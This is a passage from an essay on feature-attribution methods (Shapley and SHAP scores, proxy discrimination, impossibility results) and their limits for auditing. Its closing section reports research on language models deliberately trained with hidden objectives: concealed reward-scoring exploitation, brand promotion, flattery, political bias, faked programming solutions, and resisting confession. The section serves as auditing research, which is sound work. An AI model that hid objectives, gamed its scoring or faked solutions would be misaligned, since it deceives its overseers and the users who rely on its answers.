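Deciding what else should differ is harder. Suppose the auditor compares the customer at (1, 1) with someone at (0, 1), who was born in the country but holds a foreign passport. Both people have a flag, so both scores are 0. An auditor who matches the reference to the customer on everything except the suspect feature is again ablating one feature at a time.

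### A proxy for a protected attribute

A lender can leave the forbidden feature out of its model and use another feature that reveals it. In redlining, the classic case, a lender treats people differently based on where they live, which reveals their ethnic group.

Let a be 1 for applicants from a certain district, and let c be 1 for members of a certain ethnic group. In the extreme case, everyone from the district belongs to the group and nobody from elsewhere does, so c always equals a. Half the applicants are from the district. The model ignores c and outputs a, where 1 means refusal.

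The auditor wants scores that compare an applicant with a = c = 1 to the whole population. The Shapley value requires the average output when only some of the features are known, and the others can be filled in two ways. Interventional scores use values drawn from the whole population, while conditional scores use values drawn only from people who share the applicant's known values.

| Known features | Average output, interventional | Average output, conditional |
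|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| a = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c = 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| a = 1 and c = 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only when c alone is known. The interventional average then uses values of a from the whole population and equals 1/2. The conditional average uses only members of the group, all of whom live in the district, and equals 1.

With interventional averages, a adds 1/2 whether it comes first or second, and c adds nothing, so the scores are 1/2 for a and 0 for c. With conditional averages, whichever feature comes first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1/4. Both pairs sum to 1/2, which is the applicant's output of 1 minus the population average of 1/2. Janzing and colleagues give this arithmetic but not the story about the district.

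This lender's model doesn't use c as an input, so c's interventional score is 0, but information about c still reaches the decision, so its conditional score is 1/4. An auditor enforcing a ban on using ethnic group as an input needs the interventional score, and an auditor looking for redlining needs the conditional one.

Neither score measures how differently the lender treats the two groups. The lender refuses every member of the group and nobody else, so the gap in refusal rates is as large as possible. Yet c scores only 1/4, because it shares the credit with a and because half the population used for comparison also belongs to the group. An auditor who wants to know the size of the gap should calculate it directly from the refusal rates. A non-zero interventional score also does not prove discrimination, because a model may use a feature only to correct another one, as with a suppressor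 variable.

### The dispute over correlated features

Janzing and colleagues argue that interventional scores are correct. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers entered into the model. Changing the number for c doesn't change where the applicant lives, so a stays the same. The inputs cause the output, so we can work out the effect of changing an input without a theory of how districts and ethnic groups are related. On this view, the 1/4 for c is a mistake, because the model never uses c.

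A theorem in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023) supports the interventional side. If a model adds up separate contributions, one per feature, interventional scores recover those contributions exactly, however strongly the features depend on one another. For models whose features interact, Bordt and von Luxburg propose scores that list the interactions separately. For the fraud flag with the four combinations equally common, these scores are 1/4 for each sign and −1/4 for the pair. They let an auditor see that the signs overlap completely, which the plain scores of 1/8 each don't show.

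The case for conditional scores rests on what knowing a feature tells us about the model's output, instead of what changing the feature would do. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) want the value of a set of features to be the best guess at the model's output for someone who knows only those features. In the redlining example, anyone who knows the applicant's ethnic group can predict the refusal with certainty, so 1 is a better guess than 1/2. Aas and colleagues warn that ignoring correlations between features can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model.

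Both teams ran experiments, but each measured success by its own definition of the correct score. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and defined the correct score as a feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is the interventional score for a linear model. Aas and colleagues measured errors against Shapley values calculated from conditional averages. Each team found that its preferred method came closer to its own target. The experiments show how well software can estimate each quantity, but they don't help an auditor choose between the two.

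Aas and colleagues also suggest adding up the scores of features that depend strongly on one another. In the redlining example, the sum for district and ethnic group is 1/2 under either method, so the disagreement disappears. But the sum doesn't show whether the model uses ethnic group or only district.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) describe the choice as a catch-22 in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They call the argument over features like c the "indirect influence" debate and find serious problems with both positions.

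Interventional scores require running the model on people who don't exist, such as someone who lives in the district but doesn't belong to the group. Freiesleben and König warn against this kind of probing. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with three features, where the third is always the product of the first two, so changing one feature alone almost always produces an impossible input.

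Interventional scores can also differ between models that make the same decision about each real person. If the lender replaced its model with one that outputs c instead of a, every applicant's decision would stay the same. The interventional score would fall from 1/2 to 0 for a and rise from 0 to 1/2 for c, while both conditional scores would stay at 1/4. The change wouldn't matter to the applicants, but it would matter a great deal to someone enforcing a ban on using c as an input.

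Conditional scores require a model of how all the features are related, and the auditor may get that model wrong. They also depend on which features the auditor lists. In the two-switch alarm, each switch scored 3/8 when the switches were independent and each was on half the time. If the auditor also lists a third feature that always equals the second switch, the first switch's score rises to 5/12, and the second switch and its copy score 1/6 each. If the second switch were a protected attribute and the copy an innocent-looking proxy, the protected attribute would score 3/8 in one audit and 1/6 in the other, although the alarm works the same way in both.

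One way to deal with copies is to use causal knowledge. *Asymmetric Shapley values* proposed adding causes before their effects. If ethnic group influences where people live, c is added before a, so c gets the whole 1/2 and a gets 0. This is a third answer for the same applicant. Kumar and colleagues see a significant limitation in the scores depending so heavily on what someone already knows or assumes about causes.

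The difference between the two kinds of score may matter less in audits of whole populations. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) compared them on four prediction tasks from US census data, using a tool that detects changes in the distribution of scores, and concludes that differences between individual scores largely vanish at the population level. That can't be true in general, because in the redlining example the interventional score for c is 0 for everyone, while the conditional score is 1/4 for half the population and −1/4 for the other half.

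### Letting the application choose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, say that neither kind of score is right in general. They recommend interventional scores for understanding a particular model and conditional scores for understanding the world that produced the data, and they support this with two applications.

In the first, on credit risk, the team trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by score and, following that order, changed up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. But that ranking was bound to do better, because in a logistic regression the interventional score equals the change in log odds from setting the feature to its average. The experiment also concerns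 what applicants might change, so it is more relevant to recourse than to auditing.

The second application is the search for genes that affect how leukaemia responds to a drug. The team took real measurements of 1,000 genes, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and trained a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional scores identified more of the 40 than ranking by interventional scores, because conditional scores give credit to correlated genes that the Lasso dropped. When the team used an Elastic Net, which is less likely to drop correlated features, the model spread weight across the correlated genes, so the interventional scores spread credit across them too. A biologist could therefore also get a more useful ranking by changing the model.

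In a smaller example from the same paper that is closer to auditing, the team used health data on 25,535 people to predict who would die within five years. Their linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Conditional scores still gave body mass index some credit because it is correlated with the other features. Chen, Janizek and colleagues point out that an auditor could use such scores to detect a model's indirect dependence on a sensitive feature that its developer had left out, but add that a simple analysis of correlations could also find such proxies.

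Their rule works for the biologist, who doesn't care which model made the prediction, but an auditor often has to care about both the model and the data. An auditor who reported only the interventional score for ethnic group in the redlining model would miss the redlining. Reporting only the conditional score could wrongly suggest that the lender had entered ethnic group into its model.

### Auditing the choice of model

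A developer chooses a type of model before an auditor sees anything, and that choice can affect the SHAP scores. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, from March 2026, compared four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, using only cases in which all five made the same yes-or-no prediction. It compared the SHAP scores of every pair of models on each case, and in 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

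XGBoost and a logistic regression were used to predict from census records whether a person has a high income. In 200 cases where the two models agreed, XGBoost relied mainly on marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression relied mainly on years of education, sex and age. An audit based on the top three features would flag sex in the logistic regression but not in XGBoost. But the relationship column records whether someone is a husband or a wife, so XGBoost may well have been getting much the same information from it. The absence of sex from XGBoost's top three features is therefore no evidence that it is the fairer model.

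The study's figures warrant some caution. Two models that both predict "yes" may be 51% and 99% confident, so they may disagree more about a case than their shared label suggests. The models were also only roughly equal in accuracy, at 79.2% for the logistic regression and 81.8% to 82.7% for the others. The ten comparisons on each case pair the same five models, so they are not independent.

The study also used different software, TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression. Kumar and colleagues class the original TreeSHAP as conditional and KernelSHAP as interventional, so some of the gap may come from how the two programs fill in missing features.

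In a further experiment, two XGBoost models trained on identical data with different random seeds agreed perfectly. XGBoost and logistic regression, also trained on identical data, had an average correlation of only 0.369. The paper treats the perfect agreement as proof that randomness in training plays no part. However, XGBoost doesn't sample the data at random by default, so changing the seed probably had no effect. Neural networks compared with one another had a correlation of 0.552, barely above the 0.509 to 0.525 between models of different types. The type of model clearly matters, but other factors do too.

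Models of one type can also disagree because they were trained on the same data with different random seeds. If two features are strongly correlated and equally informative, one model may rely on the first and the next on the second. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking can then reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and still put every feature in order. They conclude that audits for proxy discrimination based on SHAP are "provably unreliable" when features are strongly correlated, and recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 models and reporting ties.

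That conclusion is too strong for an audit of one deployed model. If the model that refused an applicant uses ethnic group, and a retrained version would have used district instead, the attribution scores differ because the models differ. Caraker and colleagues accept that SHAP calculates each model's Shapley values correctly. An average over 25 models describes the developer's training procedure, and 24 of those models were never used to decide the applicant's case.

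An auditor who has to judge the developer's choice of model needs to know what each candidate model would decide about each group, as well as the chosen model's scores. The March 2026 study left out the most informative cases, those on which its five models disagreed. On average, the models agreed on only 68.3% of test cases, and for the people in the remaining 31.7% the choice of model could decide the outcome. When two candidates agree about everyone, choosing one over the other changes no decisions, but it can change which feature appears in the audit report, so an interested party can choose among several defensible explanations.

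### A checklist for reports

Publishing the choices behind a score would at least let other people check them. Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for this in July 2026. The first four items cover the model and its output, what counts as a feature, the reference, and how the method treats missing features. The next three cover the order or sampling scheme, the axioms the method satisfies, and any approximation or randomness. The last three are a sanity check, measures of faithfulness and stability, and the known weaknesses that apply.

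The items on the reference and on missing features would remove much of the confusion described above. A reader could tell why one auditor gives a sign 1/2 and another gives it 1/8, or why c scores 0 in one report and 1/4 in the next. Naming the method isn't enough, because SHAP's inventors defined its scores conditionally and then approximated them with interventional ones. Researchers also mix up the labels. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists Aas and colleagues among the supporters of interventional scores, although they argue the opposite.

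Sarpong and Commey illustrate the checklist with a credit-risk model that has 14 features. The sample report gives the kind of score (interventional) and the reference (1,000 records from the training data). It also includes a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. Someone with the model and the data could use this information to reproduce the scores. But the report doesn't include the purpose of the scores, or whether any feature is a proxy for a protected attribute.

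The checklist requires neither, so an auditor could complete all ten items and still answer the wrong question. Its first block is meant to specify the question, but no item requires the author to name the use. The checklist also doesn't require the scores under another reference, the other kind of score, or the results that the developer's alternative models would have given.

Some of the advice also favours interventional scores. For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting these by default and discussing conditional scores when the correlation between features is structural and meaningful. The checklist's measures of faithfulness mostly work by altering inputs, and altering c doesn't change the redlining model's output. An auditor who reported the conditional score of 1/4 would therefore do worse on these measures, even though that score reveals the redlining.

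Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard, so an auditor could adapt it. The auditor could add the question the scores are meant to answer, and include the protected attribute in the analysis even if it is not a model input. For the redlining model, the auditor would then report an interventional score of 0 and a conditional score of 1/4 for ethnic group, alongside the fact that the lender refuses every member of the group and nobody else.

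## Whether naming the use removes the underdetermination or moves it

Two auditors can agree on every fact about the redlining lender's model, use the explanation for the same purpose of finding out how much the district counted against an applicant, and still report different scores without either making a mistake. The district scores 1/2 if the applicant is compared with the whole population and 1 if the applicant is compared with people from outside the district.

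There are two ways to read such cases:

- Removal: once people name the use, the facts about the model determine the attribution. On this reading, the auditors haven't finished naming theirs.
- Relocation: the freedom to choose between attributions returns as a freedom to choose the use, or settings within it such as the reference.

Suppose two careful people have the same model, the same named use, and unlimited opportunity to run the model and read its weights. If naming the use removes the underdetermination, they will report the same scores unless one of them makes an error. If naming the use only moves the underdetermination, they can report different scores without any error, because of something the use left open.

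Naming the use removes the underdetermination only if the name specifies the question, the allowed changes, the reference and the form of the answer. Once two people agree on those, only arithmetic is left. A single word such as "recourse" isn't enough, because it doesn't say how far the applicant can change each feature or how many features they can change together. The main disagreement is about how to fill in the missing parts. The circumstances of the person asking may supply them, or whoever writes the explanation may have to choose them.

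### Turning a use into a yes-or-no question

The claim that naming the use removes the underdetermination looks most convincing when the use comes down to a true-or-false question. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) study two such uses, because they consider understanding a black-box model "not well defined without a concrete downstream task". For recourse, they ask whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases within some radius δ of its actual value. To detect reliance on a spurious feature such as a watermark, they ask whether the output varies or stays constant within that radius.

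They then treat reading a score as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the output stays constant near the input, and the alternative that it varies significantly. A test takes the attribution scores and returns a probability of rejecting the null. Its specificity is the probability of keeping the null when the null is true, and its sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when it is false. A perfect test has 1 for both. Someone who ignores the scores and rejects the null at random 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. The two always add up to 1 for this kind of guessing, so a useful test needs a sum above 1.

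A model with one feature, adapted from the paper's proofs, shows why scores can fail to do better. Let f(x) = ax² − x, let the actual input be x = 1, and let the reference values have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75. With only one feature, completeness fixes the score, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree:

score = f(1) − average of f = (a − 1) − 0.75a = 0.25a − 1

slope at x = 1: 2a − 1

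For a = 1, the score is −0.75 and the slope is +1. The negative score is correct as credit, because the output is 0.75 below its average at the reference, but raising x a little would raise the output. The score and slope have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens for about 31% of draws from a standard normal distribution. Their agreement in the other 69% doesn't show that the score is a fairly good guide, because the score is negative for every a below 4, which covers nearly all draws. Anyone who goes by its sign would predict almost every time that raising x lowers the output.

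The size of the score doesn't help either unless the reader already knows what kind of model produced it. Here are two models with the same reference as before.

| Model | Output at x = 1 | Average output at the reference | Score | Slope at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² − x | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 1 |
| 0.75 − 0.75x | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 |

Suppose a test outputs "rises" with probability p when the score is −0.75. It is correct for the first model with probability p and for the second with probability 1 − p. These probabilities sum to 1, as they would for a guess.

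Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this holds generally. For every complete and linear attribution method, and every test based on its scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

"Linear" here means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function, so the model reduces to one-feature problems like those in the table. The theorem also requires a class of models rich enough to include piecewise linear functions, which ordinary ReLU networks can represent. Within such a class, one can build a model with any behaviour near the input and any score, because the score also depends on the model's output elsewhere. For example, suppose the reference values are 0.87 and −0.87, equally often. Lowering the output of x² − x by 2 around those two values, without changing it between 0.9 and 1.1, raises the score at x = 1 from −0.75 to 1.25.

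This is a worst-case result. For every model that a test gets right, there is an equally simple one that it gets wrong, but the second may be one that nobody would ever train. The result also doesn't cover the plain gradient, which isn't complete and gives the exact slope at a point. The paper leaves conditional Shapley scores to future work, though with only one feature they equal the interventional ones, so the example above applies to both.

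To see whether ordinary networks behave as badly as the worst case, the team trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They calculated SHAP values and Integrated Gradients for various features and compared them with each network's behaviour near the input. In the recourse task on a wine-quality dataset, for example, they tested whether the output rose or fell as the feature increased. The pairs of sensitivity and specificity lay close to the line for random guessing. Some tests were right more than half the time, but guessing can also achieve this when one answer is more common. The results of later watermark experiments by Clark and colleagues are consistent with this, at least for spurious features.

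### Answering the question by running the model

Bilodeau and colleagues also show that brute force can solve the tasks that the scores can't. To find out whether a model uses a feature, run it on n randomly altered inputs near the original and see whether the output changes. For one feature, they prove that some test of this sort achieves

specificity = 1, sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where ε sets how large a variation the test has to detect and L is a limit on how fast the output can change as the feature changes. Specificity is 1 because a model that ignores the feature never gives a different output when only that feature changes. With L = 1, δ = 1 and ε = 0.05, each run has a one-in-ten chance of revealing the variation, so 22 runs will detect it about 90% of the time.

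Models with more features need more evaluations. The preprint version, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), gives a figure of about 20,000 evaluations for a model with ten features. By the paper's own formula, that many evaluations detect a real dependence about 88% of the time, and reaching 90% takes about 22,000. At a millisecond per evaluation, either number takes less than half a minute.

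The test requires a known L and the theorem about scores does not, but this difference does not make the comparison unfair in the example, because the scores would fail there even if L were known. Between −1 and 1, neither model in the table has a slope steeper than 3, yet the two models have the same score and move in opposite directions.

This result supports the view that naming the use removes the underdetermination. People who disagree about whether SHAP or Integrated Gradients gives the right credit don't need to settle that disagreement. If they agree on a radius and a threshold and run the model, they will get the same answer apart from sampling error.

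The later literature makes the answer harder to obtain, at least for people outside the company that built the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much someone learns about a model from an explanation of one decision. Suppose the recipient knows only that the model f belongs to some class F, such as all decision trees, and has seen its output at the input x₀. An explanation E then narrows down the possibilities:

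F_predict = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) }

F_explain = { g in F_predict : E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀) }

Günther and colleagues compare two sets of functions. The first contains those that fit the observed output, and the second contains those that would also have received the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the second set has a lower Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how well a set of functions can fit random labels. An explanation that only repeats the output is faithful to the model but doesn't rule out any of the functions that fit that output.

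By this definition, SHAP scores are uninformative if the recipient knows only that the model is a decision tree, and gradients are uninformative if they know only that it is differentiable. For example, the function x + 0.001·sin(10,000x) rises by at least 0.998 whenever x rises by 1, but its slope swings between −9 and 11 within tiny distances. You can therefore infer almost nothing from the slope at one point about how the function behaves a short distance away.

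Supporters of direct tests face the same problem, because a counterfactual explanation is also uninformative for differentiable functions in general. An applicant who learns that one altered input would have led to approval still doesn't know how the model treats nearby inputs.

Explanations become informative when the recipient knows more about the model. SHAP is informative for decision trees of small depth, and counterfactuals are informative when there is a limit on how fast the output can change. The test with n evaluations relies on the same kind of knowledge as that limit. In the one-feature example, someone who knows that the model has the form ax² − x can recover the slope from the score s, because the slope equals 8s + 7. For a score of −0.75 that gives 1, which is right for the first model in the table. The formula doesn't apply to the second model, which doesn't have this form.

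Günther and colleagues conjecture that if a model has useful explanations of this kind for every input, it must already be simple. They suggest that developers disclose how simple or robust a model is, or certify that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input. Naming the use can still remove the underdetermination, because the model's behaviour near the input is a definite fact that the bank can look up. But an applicant who receives only a list of scores may be unable to work out the answer to a well-defined question.

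A named use can also have no correct answer. Caraker and colleagues proved that a full ranking of strongly correlated features can't both reflect each model and stay stable when the model is retrained. For someone who needs all of this, naming the use removes the underdetermination by ruling out every candidate. They have to give up one of the demands, and naming the use doesn't determine which.

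### The settings that a use leaves open

Bilodeau and colleagues present their definitions of recourse and of reliance on a feature as one possible formalisation, and anyone who applies them has to choose several settings. The model x² − x at x = 1 shows how much can depend on each choice.

First, the radius determines whether the output only rises or also falls as x increases. Within 0.5 of the input, the output rises steadily. Within 1, it falls from 0 at x = 0 to −0.25 at x = 0.5, then rises to 2 at x = 2. An applicant who can move further can also lower x by 1.5, which raises the output by 0.75, exactly as much as raising x by 0.5.

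Whether the model counts as using the feature depends on the auditor's threshold for a change in output. Within 0.1 of the input, the output moves by at most 0.11. An auditor with a threshold of 0.05 will report that the model uses the feature, and one with a threshold of 0.2 will report that it doesn't.

Asking about the average effect of a change also requires deciding how likely each change is. If x is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 2, the output rises by 1/3 on average. If x can only fall, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, the output drops by 1/6 on average. Two people who ask whether changing x tends to help can therefore both calculate correctly and get answers with opposite signs.

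It also matters which features may change together, because a test that changes one feature at a time would miss both signs of the fraud flag.

Someone who thinks naming the use removes the underdetermination can answer that facts about particular people determine most of these settings. For example, whether an applicant's income could fall, and how far it could rise, are facts about the applicant that the bank could ask about. I don't think this reply works for the threshold, because no fact about the model or the applicant makes 0.05 the right amount of variation for an auditor to care about.

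 The auditor has to decide that, or a regulator has to decide it for them.

The survey by Sarpong and Commey describes attribution methods by five choices: the value function (the output when only some features are known), the reference, the path from the reference to the input, the distribution of altered inputs, and the conservation rule, which states what the scores must add up to. Suppose an applicant asks what will happen if they change their income and nothing else. Naming the use this carefully settles three of the five choices. The value function keeps the other features as they are, no path is needed because there is only one step, and no conservation rule is needed because nothing is being divided among the features. The question leaves open the reference, which is the income to try, and the distribution, which determines how to weigh the possible incomes against each other.

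### Writing the use down as a decision

A more exact way to name a use is to write it as a decision. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) requires stating the available actions, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state before any evidence arrives, and the utility of each action in each state. The value of an explanation is then how much it improves the decision.

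Their example is a physician deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and skipping it is worth ε, which is between 0 and 1 (and is not the threshold ε above). The physician should therefore order a biopsy when the probability of disease exceeds ε. Guo and colleagues set ε to 0.5 for the demonstration and compared four kinds of explanation using hospital records and chest X-rays. Two kinds that showed the physician a similar case carried more information about the disease by themselves than LIME or SHAP scores did, but all four carried much less than the patient's full data.

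So naming the use precisely did produce a ranking of explanations, but it ranks them by how much they reveal about the patient. SHAP scores could describe the model perfectly and still come last. Someone who says that the use decides which attribution is correct has to distinguish what an attribution reveals about the patient from how accurately it describes the model. An attribution must still be true of the model, even though the use determines which question it should answer.

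Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal reasoner who has the features and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation calculated from them, because it contains no new information. Real physicians may still benefit, since they can't extract everything from an X-ray unaided. An explanation's usefulness therefore depends partly on its reader, whom "medical decision support" also doesn't specify.

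The utility may also be unknown, in which case Guo and colleagues propose checking whether one explanation is better for every decision in a whole class. This would remove the underdetermination completely if one explanation were always better, but often none will be. Suppose explanation A sorts patients into two equal groups with disease risks of 10% and 50%, while explanation B puts three quarters of them at 20% and the rest at 60%. The average risk is 30% either way. Without an explanation, a physician whose ε is 0.15 would order a biopsy for everyone. A would spare the patients at 10%, and B would change nothing. A physician whose ε is 0.55 would order no biopsies without an explanation. B would lead them to biopsy the patients at 60%, and A would change nothing. Which explanation is better depends on how the physician weighs an unnecessary biopsy against a missed disease, and that weighting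 can't be learned from the model or the data.

### Van Fraassen and the problem of relevance

Philosophers of science argued about a similar problem in the 1980s. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen says that an explanation answers a why-question, and that a why-question has three parts: the fact to be explained, a contrast class of alternatives to it, and a relevance relation that determines what counts as a reason. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) repeats his example, "Why did Adam eat the apple?" The question asks why Adam rather than someone else ate it if the stress is on "Adam", and why he ate that rather than another food if the stress is on "apple".

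In feature attribution, the reference serves as the contrast class. The allowed changes and the rule for turning their effects into scores together serve as the relevance relation.

Van Fraassen thought that context can decide what explains what. Schuster and Boge describe a standard objection to the older view of explanation as deduction from laws: you can deduce the length of a flagpole from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the length of the pole. Van Fraassen replied with a story about a man who builds a tower just high enough for its shadow to fall on a certain terrace. In that context, he argued, the shadow does help explain the height of the tower.

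In *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987), Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen's theory puts no restriction on the relevance relation. For any two true statements, we can define a relation that holds between them, and the first then explains the second, at least for someone who asks the question with that relation in mind. If anything can explain anything in this way, we learn very little about something by calling it an explanation. In their example, the relevance relation is astral influence, so the positions of the stars and planets at John F. Kennedy's birth explain why he died on 22 November 1963 and not on another day.

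Even for a model as simple as x₁ + x₂, every pair of numbers is the correct attribution for some reference. At the input (1, 1), the Shapley values for the reference (r₁, r₂) are 1 − r₁ and 1 − r₂. A bank that wants to report scores of 5 and −3 can therefore choose the reference (−4, 4). These scores satisfy every Shapley axiom and add up to 2, the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the reference. Naming a use achieves nothing if it moves the underdetermination to the choice of a question and that choice is as free as the choice of reference is here.

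Harding and colleagues reply to the general worry. They note that pragmatic accounts have trouble distinguishing explanations from other informative statements. If someone doesn't know that men can't become pregnant, learning that a man takes birth control pills might make them less surprised that he isn't pregnant, but the pills don't explain why he isn't. Harding and colleagues therefore count "A because B" as true only if B was a cause of A. The conversation then determines which causes to mention. If Alice comes back from Rome with a tan, "I was in Rome" is a good explanation for a friend who assumes it was sunny there, but a poor one for a friend who knows it rained all week.

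Applied to attribution, this restriction rules out giving credit to a feature that the model ignores. It also covers the fraud flag when both signs are present. Harding and colleagues want a notion of cause that counts both events when either alone would have been enough, such as a sunny trip and a visit to a tanning salon, so both signs count as causes of the flag. But their account doesn't determine whether to split the credit equally between the two signs or divide it some other way.

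The restriction also allows the reference (−4, 4), because the model's output does depend on x₁ and x₂ in the way the scores report. The purpose of the explanation rules it out, because a refusal notice contrasts the applicant with somebody the bank approved, and if x₁ and x₂ are yes-or-no signs, no customer has the values −4 and 4. A defender of van Fraassen can make the same point about astrology. Astrological relations have no place in a scientific explanation, even if someone is curious about them, because science gives us no reason to believe in them.

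The objection is therefore serious against a theory that accepts any question, but much weaker against one that requires a real person with a real decision to make, as Freiesleben and König in effect do. The bank could still choose an applicant who barely passed or one who passed easily as the reference for its notice, but with only a few plausible references, it can no longer produce whatever numbers it likes.

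### Four kinds of remaining choice

Some of the questions left open after naming a use support the view that the underdetermination has only moved, while others have little to do with attribution. If a further fact about the model, the data or the people involved would settle the choice of attribution, the problem is ignorance. The choice is underdetermined if several attributions are still defensible for the same use once all the facts are known. People who want different uses have a political disagreement.

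| Kind of choice | Recourse | Debugging | Auditing | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters the use doesn't set | How many features the applicant may change together | Which altered input to take internal values from | How much variation in the output to ignore | Underdetermination, unless a fact about the user settles it |
| Ties | Whether to recommend more savings or more income | Which of several circuits that predict the same repair to report | Which of two sufficient signs to name first | Underdetermination, often harmless |
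| Missing facts about the world | Whether extra income would lead to extra savings | Whether a feature is a suppressor variable | How the features are related in the population | Ignorance |
| Disputes over who chooses | Who decides which changes are reasonable to ask for | Whose complaints count as faults | Whether the lender or the regulator picks the reference | Politics |

The first row gives the strongest support for the view that naming the use only moves the underdetermination, but part of that support doesn't hold up. An applicant's reach is a fact that the applicant may well know, even if it looks like a free parameter to a bank that has never asked about it. The auditor's threshold, however, has to be set by convention. A regulator could decide that auditors may ignore effects below one percentage point, and all auditors would then reach the same verdict, but someone who would have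 preferred two percentage points hasn't overlooked any fact. Such a convention can be adequate, provided that nobody presents it as a discovery about the model.

Ties are a problem for the claim that naming the use removes the underdetermination only if the claim requires a single list of scores. If it allows a set of equally good answers, the use can determine that set exactly. Günther and colleagues' definitions treat ties this way, since an explanation only has to be one of the valid ones. Suppose two altered inputs are equally close to a refused applicant's and both lead to approval, with no approved input any closer. Whichever one the bank reports, the applicant can infer that every smaller change leads to a refusal. An applicant who finds one change much easier may still care which is reported, but for that applicant the two weren't really tied.

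Rankings need similar treatment. Caraker and colleagues cite earlier work showing that feature rankings across many equally good models are inherently partial orders, in which some pairs of features have no order. Ranking such a pair first and second creates a disagreement that the facts don't support.

More work on attribution methods won't supply missing facts about the world. Haufe and colleagues list counterfactual explanations and conditional SHAP scores among the methods that give importance to suppressor variables. Switching from scores to counterfactual explanations, or from interventional to conditional scores, is therefore not enough to identify a suppressor. That takes data on how the features and the target are related. Whether a feature is a suppressor has a correct answer, and people who disagree about it could in principle settle it with better data.

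Some people also know less about the model than others. A bank can run its own model 20,000 times, but a refused applicant usually can't run it at all. So when the applicant says that the explanation could mean several things and the bank says that it is perfectly clear, both may be right, given what each knows about the model.

The fourth kind of choice, which use the explanation should serve, comes before any calculation. Freiesleben and König note that the original proposal for counterfactual explanations recommended them for understanding a decision, contesting it and obtaining recourse. An applicant who suspects age discrimination wants age in the explanation, while a bank that calls its letter "advice on how to qualify" has a reason to leave it out. A letter that mentions age and one that doesn't could both be accurate. Studying the model can't settle which one the applicant should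 get, because the dispute is about what the bank owes the people it refuses.

Choosing the question gives the bank power, but less than choosing the answer would. If the bank states its question, its reference and its allowed changes, someone with access to the model can check the scores, and someone without access can at least object that the bank chose the wrong question. Neither is possible if it publishes only the scores. Günther and colleagues cite studies in which dishonest providers manipulated explanation methods, and others in which developers could build a model and its harmless-looking explanations together. They also cite a result that such explanations are hard to audit afterwards.

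Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives some people affected by automated decisions a right to an explanation. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current methods for explaining single decisions could satisfy it without additional information, such as how robust the model is. A regulator could require that information from every provider without deciding whether the Shapley value is the right way to divide credit. But the regulator would have to take a side to say what the explanation is for, because the applicant wants to contest a refusal and the bank would prefer to give advice.

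## What this means for safety audits of language models

Unlike a lender's auditor, someone who audits a language model for safety may not know what to look for, or whether there is anything to find. For example, Wu and Che (2026) trained two language models to promote Lunaria Mousse, a dessert brand that doesn't exist, in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*. An auditor who receives such a model may have to find out what its hidden behaviour is, locate the part of the network that produces it, or assure a regulator that the model has no hidden behaviours. People call all three tasks auditing, but each uses an explanation differently.

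To find a hidden behaviour, an auditor only needs a lead. Suppose an attribution score prompts the auditor to ask the model about desserts, and the model recommends Lunaria Mousse in ten conversations out of ten. The auditor has found the behaviour even if the score was meaningless. To claim that certain internal values cause these recommendations, the auditor must be able to predict what happens when an engineer changes those values. An auditor who says that the model has no hidden behaviours must show that the search was broad enough that it would probably have found one.

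### Finding a hidden behaviour

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that objective. They then asked four teams that did not know the objective to investigate the model. Three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. This is encouraging, but it was only one model, and a team that knows the objective can't be tested on that model again.

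Sheshadri and colleagues made the exercise repeatable by using a language model as the investigator. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with four versions for each of 14 behaviours. The behaviours include flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. For each behaviour, two versions learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. Within each pair, one version received stronger training against confessing than the other.

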